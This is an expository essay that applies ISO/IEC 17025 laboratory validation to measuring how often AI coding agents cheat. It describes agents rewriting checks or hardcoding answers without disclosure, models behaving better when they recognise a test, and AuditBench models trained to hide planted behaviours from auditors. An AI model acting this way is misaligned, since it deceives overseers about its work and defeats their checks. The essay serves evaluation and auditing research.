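# Laboratory method validation under ISO/IEC 17025 as a template for AI evaluators

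## What ISO/IEC 17025 requires and what a propensity test is

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water or the strength of steel use it to show customers and regulators that their results can be trusted. Organisations that test AI systems also publish figures, including rates of misbehaviour such as cheating or deception, and readers similarly worry about whether another competent tester would have got the same results.

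ISO/IEC 17025 began in 1978 as ISO/IEC Guide 25 and became a full standard in 1999, according to LIMSWiki's encyclopedia article *ISO/IEC 17025*. The current third edition, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), applies to any organisation that carries out tests, whatever its size. Its definition of a laboratory is not limited to chemistry or physics.

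### Accreditation and its scope

A laboratory can follow the standard without seeking formal recognition. One that wants recognition applies to an accreditation body, usually a national one such as COFRAC in France or ENAC in Spain. Assessors from that body examine how the laboratory works. If they are satisfied, the body accredits the laboratory, formally recognising its competence to carry out named tests. The scope of accreditation lists those tests and their methods.

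Accreditation covers only the work within a laboratory's scope. Clause 5.3 requires a laboratory to define which of its activities conform to the standard and to claim conformity only for those, excluding any it permanently outsources. Accreditation for testing lead in water therefore does not cover the same laboratory's tests for lead in blood. Similarly, "accredited AI evaluator" would be an incomplete description, because an evaluator could be accredited for a test of programming skill but not for a test of cheating.

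Scopes for newer kinds of testing can take work to define. Under the European Union's cybersecurity certification scheme, laboratories that test the security of chips and software need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, records an April 2026 workshop on problems those bodies had with the scheme, especially how to accredit the security laboratories and what their scopes should cover.

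People often confuse accreditation with certification of a management system. An auditor who certifies a company to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, confirms that the company runs its quality system as the standard prescribes, but does not establish whether any particular test gives correct results. ISO/IEC 17025 also has management requirements, in clause 8, which a laboratory may meet with an ISO 9001 system. In addition, it requires technical competence, including suitable staff, equipment and methods, and evidence that the methods work. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, is a management-system standard like ISO 9001, so an AI company could be certified to it without any outsider having checked the company's measurements.

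### Recognition across borders

Accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass sign an agreement to accept one another's accredited reports as technically equivalent, according to UKAS, the British body. In June 2026 European Accreditation counted 44 signatories among its 47 members. It had planned 21 peer evaluations for the year and was due to be re-evaluated itself in the second half.

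Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has been responsible for that re-evaluation since 1 January 2026. It took over the worldwide arrangement for laboratories from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the one for certifiers from the International Accreditation Forum. ILAC had 121 signatories representing 122 economies, according to its *Update from the Secretariat* from late 2025.

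Little changed for laboratories. ILAC promised continuity in its launch statement, with one arrangement covering everything the two older ones had covered, and European Accreditation lists testing under ISO/IEC 17025 among the new arrangement's eleven scopes. According to *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark*, from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, Global ACI paused its new mark in April 2026 while it registers the trademark, and laboratories that already had permission to use ILAC's mark may continue to use it.

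Recognition between accreditation bodies does not by itself bind governments. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, notes that the arrangement leads to mutual recognition of results only where a law or contract refers to it. A cheating rate measured by an accredited British laboratory would carry legal weight abroad only if the foreign regulator's rules provided for it.

The 2017 edition of the standard remains in force. ISO's record dates its confirmation to August 2023, and there is no public sign of a successor. In July 2026 the Japanese Standards Association reported on the ISO committee that maintains the standard. Its slides, *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), describe new editions of the companion standards for inspection bodies and for certifiers of persons, and a coming one for product certifiers, but no revision of ISO/IEC 17025. ILAC's *AIC Update*, which covers October 2025 meetings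 where about 60 people discussed the standard's application, describes none either. These documents don't rule out a revision, but they make an imminent fourth edition look unlikely.

### Propensity tests and the cheating agent

A propensity test measures how often an AI system behaves in a certain way under stated conditions, whereas a capability test measures what the system can do.

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write code and run programs without a person approving each step. A capability test counts how many programming tasks the agent solves. A propensity test might use the same tasks to count how often the agent cheats, for example by rewriting the automatic checks its code has to pass, or by writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. The rate of such cheating is a good running example because the cheating is easy to picture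 and often leaves traces in the code.

An evaluator measures an agent's propensity to cheat by running it through scenarios. A scenario is one task, with its files, its instructions and some opportunity to cheat, such as permission to edit the checks on its work. A rollout is one complete run of the agent through a scenario. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same agent may cheat in one rollout and work honestly in the next, and the evaluator therefore runs each scenario many times. The scaffold is the software around the model: the tools it can call, the loop that feeds results back to it, and its standing instructions. A second language model, called the judge model, classifies each rollout as cheating or not, so that people don't have to read thousands of long transcripts.

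Suppose an evaluator writes 40 scenarios and runs each 25 times, and a judge model marks 60 of the 1,000 rollouts as cheating. The result is a rate of 6%, but the agent might have cheated more often on harder tasks, or less often in a scaffold whose instructions included a warning that a person would review the code. A judge with a stricter definition of cheating might have marked 90 rollouts. Metrologists call the quantity a tester intends to measure, together with the conditions that define it, the measurand. Here it has to include at least the kind of task, the scaffold and the definition of cheating, so "the agent's honesty" is not specific enough to be a measurand.

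Propensity tests differ most from capability tests in what a single result shows and how freely the tester can change the setup. In a capability test, one well-documented success shows that a system can do something, whereas failures may only show that the tester asked badly. Capability testers can therefore improve the scaffold until the system does its best. Propensity testers can't, because new instructions may change the behaviour whose frequency they are measuring. If the test measures how often an agent cheats, a single instance shows little more than that the rate is above zero. Ability still matters, because an agent too weak to notice the shortcut will have a low cheating rate, which should not reassure anyone. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, could also make its behaviour in the test scenarios a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

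### Verification and validation

Two common claims about ISO/IEC 17025 are wrong, or at least much too simple: that laboratories must validate their methods, and that validation means getting other laboratories to reproduce the results.

ISO/IEC define verification as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". Validation is verification in which those requirements are adequate for an intended use. Their example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory might also validate for human serum. Even if the procedure performs exactly as specified on water, it may not be good enough for serum.

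A laboratory that uses a standard method as written and within its intended scope only needs to verify it, because someone else has already done the harder work of validating it. Clause 7.2.1.5 requires the laboratory to show, before it introduces the method, that it can achieve the required performance, and to keep the records. *Minimum verification requirements for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2025), from the Irish accreditation body INAB, describes verification as demonstrating, in the laboratory that will use the method, the performance that an earlier validation found.

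Clause 7.2.2.1 requires laboratories to validate non-standard methods, methods they have developed themselves, and standard methods that they modify or use outside the intended scope. IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), a draft for assessors in the IEC's certification schemes, reproduces the clause, which requires validation to be "as extensive as is necessary to meet the needs of the given application". It sets no fixed number of trials or participating laboratories. An evaluator who wants to know whether one agent cheats far more than another could justify a less extensive validation than an evaluator whose figure will determine whether a company may release a product.

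*Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), from Luxembourg's accreditation body OLAS, shows how validation takes more work than verification. For quantitative tests, OLAS generally expects evidence on repeatability, accuracy and measurement uncertainty for both. Validation normally adds detection and quantification limits, specificity and robustness, which verification includes only where appropriate. OLAS accepts that, depending on the method or field, some of these characteristics may not apply, or a literature study may be enough to assess them. For qualitative tests, which return a yes or a no, OLAS treats measurement uncertainty as not applicable. A propensity test is partly qualitative and partly quantitative, because the judge returns a yes or a no for each rollout but the evaluator reports a rate. The stricter quantitative requirements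 seem the right ones to apply, since readers will use the rate.

An evaluator who writes new scenarios and picks a judge model has a laboratory-developed method on any reading, and so has to validate it. OLAS treats a method as standard once an independent body has validated it under a recognised protocol. If such a body did this for a cheating test, other evaluators could run the test unaltered and would only need to verify that they run it properly. An evaluator who swapped in a different judge model would have to validate the modified method, though OLAS allows a lighter validation for minor changes. OLAS also accepts that publication in an international scientific journal can sometimes make a method standard, but it leaves its technical auditors to decide whether a method counts as standard, so a well-known published benchmark might qualify with one auditor and not with another.

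When a laboratory changes a validated method, it must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again if the change undermines the original evidence. Evaluators who update their scaffold every few weeks would have to determine the effect of each update.

As for the second half of the shorthand, a note to clause 7.2.2.1 lists six techniques of validation, which a laboratory can use singly or in combination:

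- measuring bias and precision with reference materials, which are stable items with a known property value
- assessing systematically the factors that influence the result
- testing robustness by varying controlled parameters, such as the temperature of an incubator
- comparing results with those of other validated methods
- interlaboratory comparison, in which two or more laboratories test the same or similar items under agreed conditions
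- evaluating uncertainty from theory and from practical experience with the method

Interlaboratory comparison is one of six options for validating a method. The standard introduces the list with "can", which marks a possibility, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement, so a laboratory could validate a test for cheating entirely by itself.

### Uncertainty and continuing checks

Clause 7.6 allows no such exception. A testing laboratory must identify what contributes to measurement uncertainty, meaning the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity being measured, and must account for every significant contribution, including sampling. If the nature of the test rules out a rigorous evaluation, the laboratory must still estimate the uncertainty from theory or experience. For the cheating agent, the obvious contribution is random variation between rollouts. Another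 is the choice of 40 scenarios out of all those the evaluator might have written, and a third is the judge model's mistakes. An error bar that covers only the first would not meet the clause if the other two were significant, as they may well be.

Clause 7.7 covers routine use of a method after validation. Laboratories must monitor their results so that trends are visible, using, where appropriate, means such as reference materials, repeat tests, retests of retained items, and blind samples. For a judge model, a blind sample could be a transcript that people have already classified carefully, mixed in with new ones.

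The same clause requires a laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories "where available and appropriate", through proficiency testing (a comparison that an organiser uses to judge each participant's performance), other interlaboratory comparisons, or both. An evaluator who runs the only cheating test of its kind therefore does not breach this requirement. Once a suitable comparison exists, not taking part becomes hard to defend, and OLAS calls participation essential in that case. Fields with few laboratories are a familiar problem, and European Accreditation published guidelines in the first half of 2026 on how to judge small interlaboratory comparisons.

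An AI evaluator with no partner laboratories can still be accredited. This means that a propensity test could be accredited even though no second laboratory had ever tried to reproduce it, and many people would assume that accreditation involves such a check.

### Impartiality and reporting

Under clause 4.1, the laboratory is responsible for its own impartiality and must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its work. It must continually look for risks to its impartiality and be able to show how it removes or minimises any it finds. A note to the clause lists ownership, shared resources, finances and contracts among the possible sources of risk. An evaluator whose income depends on the agent's developer would have to deal with several of these.

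However, the clause does not require organisational independence, so an accredited laboratory may not be independent. A relationship does not necessarily pose a risk to impartiality, and clause 5.1 allows a laboratory to be a defined part of a larger legal entity. An AI developer's internal testing team could therefore seek accreditation in its own right if it could show how it kept the company's interests out of its results.

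Clause 7.8 governs reports, and several of its requirements bear directly on AI. A report must normally identify the method and, unambiguously, the item under test. A product name is hardly enough to identify a hosted model that the developer can change overnight, so the evaluator needs a version that stays fixed. The report must also state that the results relate only to the items tested, and record any additions to or departures from the method. If the customer supplied the sample, the report must state that the results apply to the sample as received. If a developer lent an evaluator an early version of an agent and later released another, this statement would make clear that the results apply only to the early version.

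The report must include measurement uncertainty whenever it is relevant to the validity or use of the result, which for a cheating rate is nearly always. The report may also include interpretations, but only from people the laboratory has authorised to give them, and it must label them as interpretations and base them on results from the tested item. If an agent cheated in 6% of rollouts, that rate is a result, but a claim that the agent will cheat at about the same rate in a customer's office is an interpretation, and the laboratory would have to document its grounds for it.

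## What a validation file for a propensity test would have to contain

An evaluator who invents a test for cheating has to validate it, and the accreditation body's assessors will want to see the evidence. Chemists in the same position can use guidance from Eurachem, a European network that works on the quality of chemical measurement. *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (Magnusson and Örnemark, 2014) suggests a simple layout for the file. It starts with the method, the measurand (the quantity to be measured) and the intended use, followed by a plan. Each performance characteristic, such as the detection limit, then has its own section giving the requirement, the experiment and the result. The file ends with a statement of whether the method is fit for purpose. Eurachem's *Guides* page lists a third edition from 2025, which has a new section on sampling, and a supplement on planning.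 Eurachem advises setting a target for each characteristic before starting any experiments.

A file only has to cover the characteristics that matter for the result being reported. Magnusson and Örnemark give an example from the pharmaceutical industry. A laboratory that measures how much of an impurity a drug contains has to establish selectivity, range, bias, precision and the lowest amount it can quantify, while one that only checks whether the impurity exceeds a limit needs just selectivity and a detection limit. Reporting that an agent cheats often enough to detect is like checking the limit, and reporting that it cheats at a rate of 6% is like measuring the impurity.

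### Stating the measurand

For the agent that cheated in 6% of 1,000 rollouts, a full measurand statement might define the rate as the percentage of rollouts that count as cheating, where:

- the model is one dated snapshot, which the developer has agreed not to alter
- the scaffold is a numbered version of a named agent framework, with its standing instructions reproduced in full, tools to read and write files and run programs, and no internet access
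- the scenarios are Python repair tasks that a documented procedure could generate from public code, each with 5 to 50 automatic checks that the agent has permission to edit, and all scenarios count equally
- the sampling settings are a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the model's output is), at most 200 tool calls, and no replies from a user
- cheating means that the agent edits, deletes or bypasses a valid check, or writes code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem, and does not disclose this in its final message
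- a rollout counts once, however often the agent cheats in it, and it counts if at least two of three trained reviewers with the full transcript and final files would say that it meets the definition.

Several of these choices could change the result substantially. An agent that bypasses a check and discloses it is not cheating under this definition, but it would be under a definition that left out disclosure. Water laboratories must similarly choose whether to measure total lead or dissolved lead, and Magnusson and Örnemark warn that the definition of the measurand is critical whenever a substance can occur in more than one form.

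The file would have to describe the population of scenarios that the evaluator's 40 were sampled from. Without that description, the 6% applies only to those 40 scenarios. The rate in a customer's office, where the agent will mostly do other kinds of work, is a different measurand.

Templates exist for much of this paperwork. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) offer a form of 27 questions about an evaluation, including who made it, what it measures, where its data came from and who or what judges the outputs. They tried it on three well-known benchmarks, one of which uses a language model as judge. A completed form would make it much easier to spot a missing scaffold version or an unnamed judge, but it would only describe the test. An assessor would also need experiments showing that the test works.

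### The judge model as an instrument

The measurand statement above mentions human reviewers but deliberately leaves out the judge model. The reviewers' verdict defines what counts as cheating, and the judge is an instrument that estimates that verdict cheaply. The judge can therefore be wrong, and the evaluator has to find out how often.

ISO/IEC 17025 counts software as laboratory equipment. The laboratory must verify that equipment meets specified requirements before putting it into service or returning it to service, and it remains responsible for equipment outside its permanent control. A judge model that runs on an AI company's servers seems to be equipment of that last kind.

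Before judge models of this kind existed, *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) treated benchmark datasets built from human ratings as instruments. Its example was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Thirteen people rated all the pairs, and another 16 rated only 200 of them. Welty and colleagues complained that researchers very often used such datasets to compare two AI systems without reporting whether the dataset could detect a difference as small as the one between them. They also argued that changing the raters' guidelines creates a new instrument. On that view, a new prompt for the judge model also creates a new instrument, and a new version of the judge certainly does.

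Keeping the version fixed can be hard. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) tested six language models in September 2026, but the two newest were available only under undated names, so anyone who repeats the work may reach a different model. An evaluator can avoid this by using a judge with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

To validate the judge, the evaluator needs to measure how often it misses cheating and how often it flags honest rollouts, using transcripts that people have already classified. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the rollouts with cheating and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If an agent cheats in 6% of rollouts, the judge will flag about 6.3%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the agent cheats in 0.5%, the judge will flag about 1.4%, almost three times the true rate, and most of the flags will be false alarms. So a judge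 that is accurate enough for one agent may be too inaccurate for an agent that cheats less often.

Reviewers can count false alarms by rereading only the 60 marked rollouts, but they would have to search the 940 unmarked ones for missed cheating. If the judge missed six cases, a random sample of 200 unmarked rollouts would contain about one, which is too few to estimate the miss rate. The practical solution is to add transcripts known to contain cheating, perhaps from a model that the evaluator told to cheat.

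Chemists call this spiking, and Magnusson and Örnemark caution that it makes a method look better than it is. Added lead usually binds to the sample less tightly than lead that was already there, so it's easier to extract. Staged cheating may similarly be more blatant than real cheating, in which case the 90% would be too high. Reviewers also disagree, which limits how reliable any reference classification can be.

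### The performance characteristics one by one

ISO/IEC 17025 lists performance characteristics as examples, so a laboratory has to choose the relevant ones. Nearly all of them seem relevant to a test that reports a rate. The last column of this table is a judgement about what a competent evaluator could do now, though few evaluators may have done it.

| Characteristic | Lead in drinking water | Rate of cheating | Could evaluators supply it today? |
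|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | The signal comes from lead and not from another metal | The judge marks cheating and not honest mistakes | Yes |
| Detection limit | Lowest concentration that the laboratory can reliably tell from none | Lowest rate that the evaluator can reliably tell from zero | Yes, for a given judge and number of rollouts |
| Range | Concentrations and types of water for which results are good enough | Rates, tasks and transcript lengths for which results are good enough | For the judge, but hardly for the whole test |
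| Robustness | Small changes in temperature or acidity don't matter | Small changes in wording or time limits don't matter | Yes, at some expense |
| Precision | Spread of repeated results | Spread of repeated rates | Within one laboratory |
| Bias | Average difference from an accepted concentration | Average difference from an accepted rate | For the judge only |
| Uncertainty | Spread of values that the concentration could reasonably have | Spread of values that the rate could reasonably have | Only in part |

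To test selectivity, Magnusson and Örnemark recommend adding the substances most likely to interfere and seeing whether the result changes. An evaluator could do the same, without knowing any agent's true cheating rate, by using scenarios that invite behaviour resembling cheating. In one, a check might be wrong, so a conscientious programmer would correct it. In another, the specification might ask for a fixed table of values, which looks like hardcoded answers. A judge could also mistake a weak agent's half-finished code for cheating.

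The detection limit depends on blanks, meaning samples that contain none of the substance. Evaluators can make something close to a blank by removing the opportunity to cheat, for example by keeping the checks and expected answers on a machine the agent can't reach. Almost any mark is then a false alarm. At the 1% false-alarm rate assumed above, 1,000 blank rollouts would produce about 10 marks, with a standard deviation of about 3 if the rollouts are independent. A common rule of thumb in Magnusson and Örnemark's guide sets the detection limit at three standard deviations, here about nine marks, or 0.9 percentage points of cheating. This evaluator therefore couldn't reliably tell a rate of 0.5% from zero.

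A perfect judge would help, but an agent that cheats once in 1,000 rollouts on average would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 rollouts without cheating.

Magnusson and Örnemark distinguish the working range of an instrument from that of the whole method. A laboratory tests the instrument with prepared solutions, and the method with samples of known content that it takes through every step. They want the method's range established for each matrix, the material that surrounds the substance, such as tap water or seawater. In a propensity test, the judge corresponds to the instrument, and its range is fairly easy to test. A judge that does well on transcripts of 50 steps may miss a single edit in a transcript of 2,000, so the evaluator should try it on both. To test the range of the whole method, the evaluator would need agents with known cheating rates, ideally from very low to very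 high. A test can also saturate at the top end if its scenarios are so tempting that nearly every agent cheats, because bad agents and worse ones then get about the same score.

One efficient design for testing robustness, which Magnusson and Örnemark call ruggedness, makes small changes to seven factors across eight experiments. For the cheating test, these factors could include the wording of the task, the names of the tools, the time limit and the judge's prompt. At 1,000 rollouts per experiment, the design would take 8,000 rollouts, which many evaluators could manage.

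Interpreting the results is harder. If changing the temperature by a few degrees changes a lead measurement, the method has a weakness, and the chemist writes a tolerance into the instructions, such as 105 ± 2 °C. But if a slightly different instruction changes an agent's cheating rate, the agent's behavior may really have changed, in which case the wording belongs in the measurand statement. If an agent is sensitive to many such details, the statement would have to be so specific that the result would hardly apply to any other conditions.

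To measure precision, Magnusson and Örnemark want laboratories to repeat the entire procedure each time and find the typical variability of their results, not the smallest they can achieve. An evaluator therefore can't just rerun the judge on stored transcripts, or reuse the same 40 scenarios if it would generate new ones in routine use. Magnusson and Örnemark describe three levels of precision. Repeatability covers one analyst and one set of equipment over a short time, intermediate precision covers different analysts and equipment in the same laboratory over a longer time, and reproducibility covers different laboratories. Typical protocols ask for 6 to 15 repeats. A single evaluator could do that for the first two levels, but reproducibility would require 6 to 15 evaluators willing to run the same cheating test, and they would be hard to find.

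An uncertainty estimate has to combine long-term precision with bias, the uncertainty of the bias, and anything else that matters. Reporting precision alone can be badly misleading, according to *Analytical Bias*, a 1997 paper on chemical measurement, because discrepancies between laboratories and between methods are often very large compared with the uncertainties that individual laboratories report. ILAC (2021), in guidance for testing laboratories, concedes that the evaluation of uncertainty has not matured equally in all areas of testing, despite two decades of guidelines. AI evaluators would be starting later and at a disadvantage, because they have so little information about bias.

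### Bias without an accepted value

A laboratory finds a method's bias by comparing the average of its results with a reference value. A water laboratory can buy a certified reference material, here water with a certified lead content, and measure it ten times. It could also add a known amount of lead to a sample, or measure a sample by another method that chemists already trust. Each approach needs a value from outside the method under test, and no one has such a value for an agent's propensity to cheat.

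Bias can still be meaningful here even though the true rate is unknown. Welty and colleagues point out that metrologists regard every true value as unknowable, which would include the lead content of the certified water. The water's producer has normally measured its lead content by several methods, or by one of the highest quality, and stated an uncertainty. Other chemists accept the value as good enough to judge their own results against. AI evaluators need an accepted value of this kind, and they could produce part of one.

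The evaluators could at least produce a reference value for the measurand defined above. If three reviewers each read all 1,000 transcripts, their verdicts would give a rate to compare with the judge's. At 20 minutes per transcript, this would take 1,000 hours of reviewing, which is expensive but straightforward.

The reviewers could not establish how often the agent cheats in ordinary use, which is usually what readers want to know. Logs of real work would be the closest evidence, but outside evaluators may not be able to get them, and customers' tasks often lack the clear checks that make cheating easy to spot. If the agent recognises artificial scenarios and behaves better in them, every test built from such scenarios could have the same bias, and agreement between the tests would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

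Economists face a similar problem when they ask people how much a cleaner river is worth to them. There is no market price to compare the answers with, so they check whether the answers change as they should. Alexander and Kling applied these checks to language models, which they asked to advise an imaginary household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at various tax levels. Support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this most basic check. It recommended voting yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the policy would cost $3,000 a year and the household's annual income was $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every such check that Alexander and Kling could score, but their valuations averaged about four and six times the human estimates, respectively.

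An evaluator could build similar checks into a cheating test. The measured rate of cheating should probably rise when a task is impossible to solve honestly, and it shouldn't change when someone renames the files. Failing either check would be a good reason to distrust the test. But passing both would establish little about bias, because the economists' result shows that answers can be coherent and still several times too high.

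### Letting the procedure define the quantity

Some industries avoid the problem by using an operationally defined measurand, a quantity that the measuring procedure defines. Octane number, for example, describes how well a petrol resists knocking, which happens when fuel ignites by itself in the engine. A laboratory runs the petrol in a standardised test engine and finds the mixture of iso-octane and another pure fuel that knocks equally. The octane number is the percentage of iso-octane in that mixture. The same petrol may score 95 by the "research" method and 85 by the "motor" method, which runs the engine faster and hotter. Both numbers are correct, because petrol has no true octane number independent of the method.

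Dietary fibre is, roughly, whatever is left of a food after a prescribed treatment with enzymes. The hardness of steel is the size or depth of the dent that a specified tip leaves under a specified load. When the method defines the quantity in this way, Magnusson and Örnemark explain, the method's bias is zero by definition. A laboratory can still introduce bias, for instance by misreading the instructions, so the main concern is whether laboratories that use the same method get comparable results.

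Evaluators could do the same with cheating. They would agree on a protocol that fixed the scenarios, scaffold, settings, judge model and judge prompt, and whatever rate came out would be the agent's rate under that protocol. The judge would then be part of the definition, so its false alarms would no longer count as errors. This would make validation much easier, but evaluators could then claim only that an agent scores 6% on this protocol, not that it cheats in 6% of coding tasks.

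People accept the narrow claim for petrol because long experience has shown how fuels with a given octane number perform in cars. Food regulators define some legal limits by one specified method, so a result from that method is what they need. Evaluators don't yet have a comparable record connecting any protocol's cheating rate with cheating in ordinary use. Until they do, a customer could learn almost nothing from an operationally defined rate, even if it is very reproducible. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise with petrol.

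Operational definitions also need a shared procedure that lasts. If each evaluator has its own protocol, two rates of 6% are no more comparable than numbers from two hardness scales. If a protocol names a hosted judge model, evaluators could no longer follow it once the company withdrew the model, which is another reason to prefer a judge they can store themselves.

Metrological traceability is another problem. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each step contributing to the uncertainty. For a lead measurement, the chain runs from the instrument through calibration solutions to the International System of Units (SI). A cheating rate is one count divided by another, so it has no unit to trace. Instead, the classification of the rollouts needs a reference. A chain might run from the judge to a set of transcripts that reviewers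 have classified, and from there to the written definition of cheating.

Where traceability to the SI is technically impossible, clause 6.5 of the standard accepts other references, such as the certified values of reference materials. It also accepts a clearly described method that people regard as fit for the purpose, if suitable comparisons support its results. The obvious comparison would be with other laboratories that use the same protocol. So an evaluator can validate a cheating test without other laboratories, but it may struggle to show traceability if its only reference is a protocol that no one else uses.

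### Models with planted behaviours as reference materials

Evaluators who want to keep the broader claim could try to make the missing reference materials by training models to misbehave in a known way. Such models would have some advantages over bottled water as reference materials, which have to be homogeneous and stable. Copies of a model's weights are identical and don't degrade, and any number of laboratories could test the same model.

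*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models that might be suitable. The main set is built from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, and contains 14 planted behaviours, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. In one behaviour close to the running example, the model is given an impossible programming problem, hardcodes the test cases and presents the result as a complete solution.

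The team trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Some models were trained on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others were trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team then trained them not to, using two methods, one more effective than the other. Combining the methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

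A reference material for a cheating rate also needs an assigned rate. To check that the planting had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios for each behaviour, had a language model score the responses from 0 to 10, and counted those that scored 5 or more. All the trained models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. This is good evidence that the behaviours are there, but the percentages would make poor assigned values. Fifty scenarios leave a wide margin of error, and checking a judge model against these percentages would only compare it with another judge model. The trained models also need an instruction saying they are "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", which an evaluator's ordinary scaffold wouldn't contain.

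The main experiment tested whether an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could work out what each model was hiding. The investigator chatted with the model, in most setups with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. It had 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 tool setups. Its success depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of attempts on models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours.

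The best tool had a second model write many opening texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. On the easier models, it raised success from 40.2% with chat alone to 86.6%. On the hardest models, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who validated the tool on only one of these groups would have misjudged how well it worked on the other.

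Chemists would call this a problem of commutability. A reference material is commutable if it behaves in the test as real samples do, meaning that the relationship between two methods' results is the same for both. Medical laboratories often have this problem with processed blood serum. Two analysers may agree on fresh patient samples but disagree on a freeze-dried control.

*AuditBench* is only indirect evidence about cheating tests, because the investigator identified behaviours rather than measuring how often they occurred. Still, if models with the same planted behaviour differ this much, they can't all be good substitutes for a model that picked up the behaviour in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. They recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model, since no one knows which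 kind will most resemble future frontier models.

Chemists sometimes get more realistic samples by introducing the substance earlier. Magnusson and Örnemark mention flour made from cereal that was sprayed with herbicide while growing, which binds the herbicide more tightly than stirring it into the flour would. The AI counterpart might be a model that learned to cheat because its training rewarded it for passing checks. But chemists still have to find out how much herbicide ended up in the flour, and evaluators would have to find out how often the model cheats, which is what the test they are validating is supposed to measure.

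An evaluator could also build an agent with a random switch that tells it to cheat in 6% of rollouts. If the agent always obeyed, the evaluator would know its cheating rate in advance and could use it to check the judge and the counting. But because the cheating would be staged, the test would not show whether the scenarios tempt an ordinary agent as real work does. The better a reference agent's cheating rate is known, the less the agent seems to resemble those that evaluators want to test.

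Evaluators can test commutability without knowing any true rates. They would need two independently designed cheating tests, perhaps a dozen ordinary agents, and some models with planted cheating. If the ordinary agents' results on the two tests lie close to a line, and the planted models' results lie close to the same line, the planted models are commutable for those two tests. The *AuditBench* audits covered only models with planted behaviours, so they can't show whether such models are commutable. But the models are public and include versions with planted hardcoding, so an evaluator with a second cheating test could start the experiment now.

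## The statistics of repeatability, reproducibility and uncertainty for behaviour rates

When several laboratories run the same test on the same item, their results differ partly by chance and partly because no two laboratories work in quite the same way. ISO 5725, the international series of standards on the accuracy of measurement methods, has a simple model for separating the two. Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, write it as

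$$y = m + B + e$$

Here $y$ is a single result and $m$ is the general mean. $B$ is the laboratory effect, the amount by which one laboratory's results tend to run high or low, and $e$ is the residual, a random error that changes with each repeat. $B$ averages to zero over many laboratories, and $e$ averages to zero over many repeats.

A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The model's repeatability variance, $\sigma_r^2$, is the variance of $e$, and its between-laboratory variance, $\sigma_L^2$, is the variance of $B$. Their sum is the reproducibility variance, $\sigma_R^2$, which describes how much single results differ when each comes from a different laboratory.

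For the cheating agent, $y$ is the outcome of one rollout, and $e$ includes the randomness in the model's output. $B$ could include anything that the evaluators' shared protocol leaves open, such as the speed of their servers, the version of a software library or the company that hosts the judge model. A single evaluator can estimate $\sigma_r^2$ by repeating the test, but it can't estimate $\sigma_L^2$ this way because its $B$ is the same every time.

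### Yes-or-no outcomes

Chemists normally assume that results scatter around each laboratory's mean in a bell curve, with the same repeatability variance in every laboratory. This assumption fails for rollouts, because each one either contains cheating or doesn't. If a laboratory's underlying rate is $p$, the variance of a single rollout's result is $p(1-p)$. A laboratory with a rate of 8.5% will therefore have about four times the repeatability variance of one with a rate of 2%, even if both work equally carefully.

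Rare events also make it harder to check whether laboratories differ. The usual chi-squared test relies on an approximation that needs about five expected events per laboratory. At a cheating rate of 2%, that requires about 250 rollouts in each.

Takeshita and Suzuki use a beta-binomial model instead, which has two stages. Each laboratory first gets its own underlying rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The number of positive results in that laboratory then follows a binomial distribution, as if someone had tossed a biased coin once per test. The mean rate is $a/(a+b)$, and the variances are

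$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{ab}{(a+b)(a+b+1)},\qquad \sigma_L^2=\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)},\qquad \sigma_R^2=\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2}$$

It follows that $a+b$ equals $\sigma_r^2/\sigma_L^2$, so a large $a+b$ means that the laboratories agree closely, and that $\sigma_R^2$ equals the mean rate times one minus the mean rate. At a mean of 5%, the reproducibility variance is 0.0475 however closely the laboratories agree. Evaluators who copied the chemists' habit of reporting the reproducibility variance would therefore reveal nothing about agreement between laboratories, so they have to report the between-laboratory variance separately.

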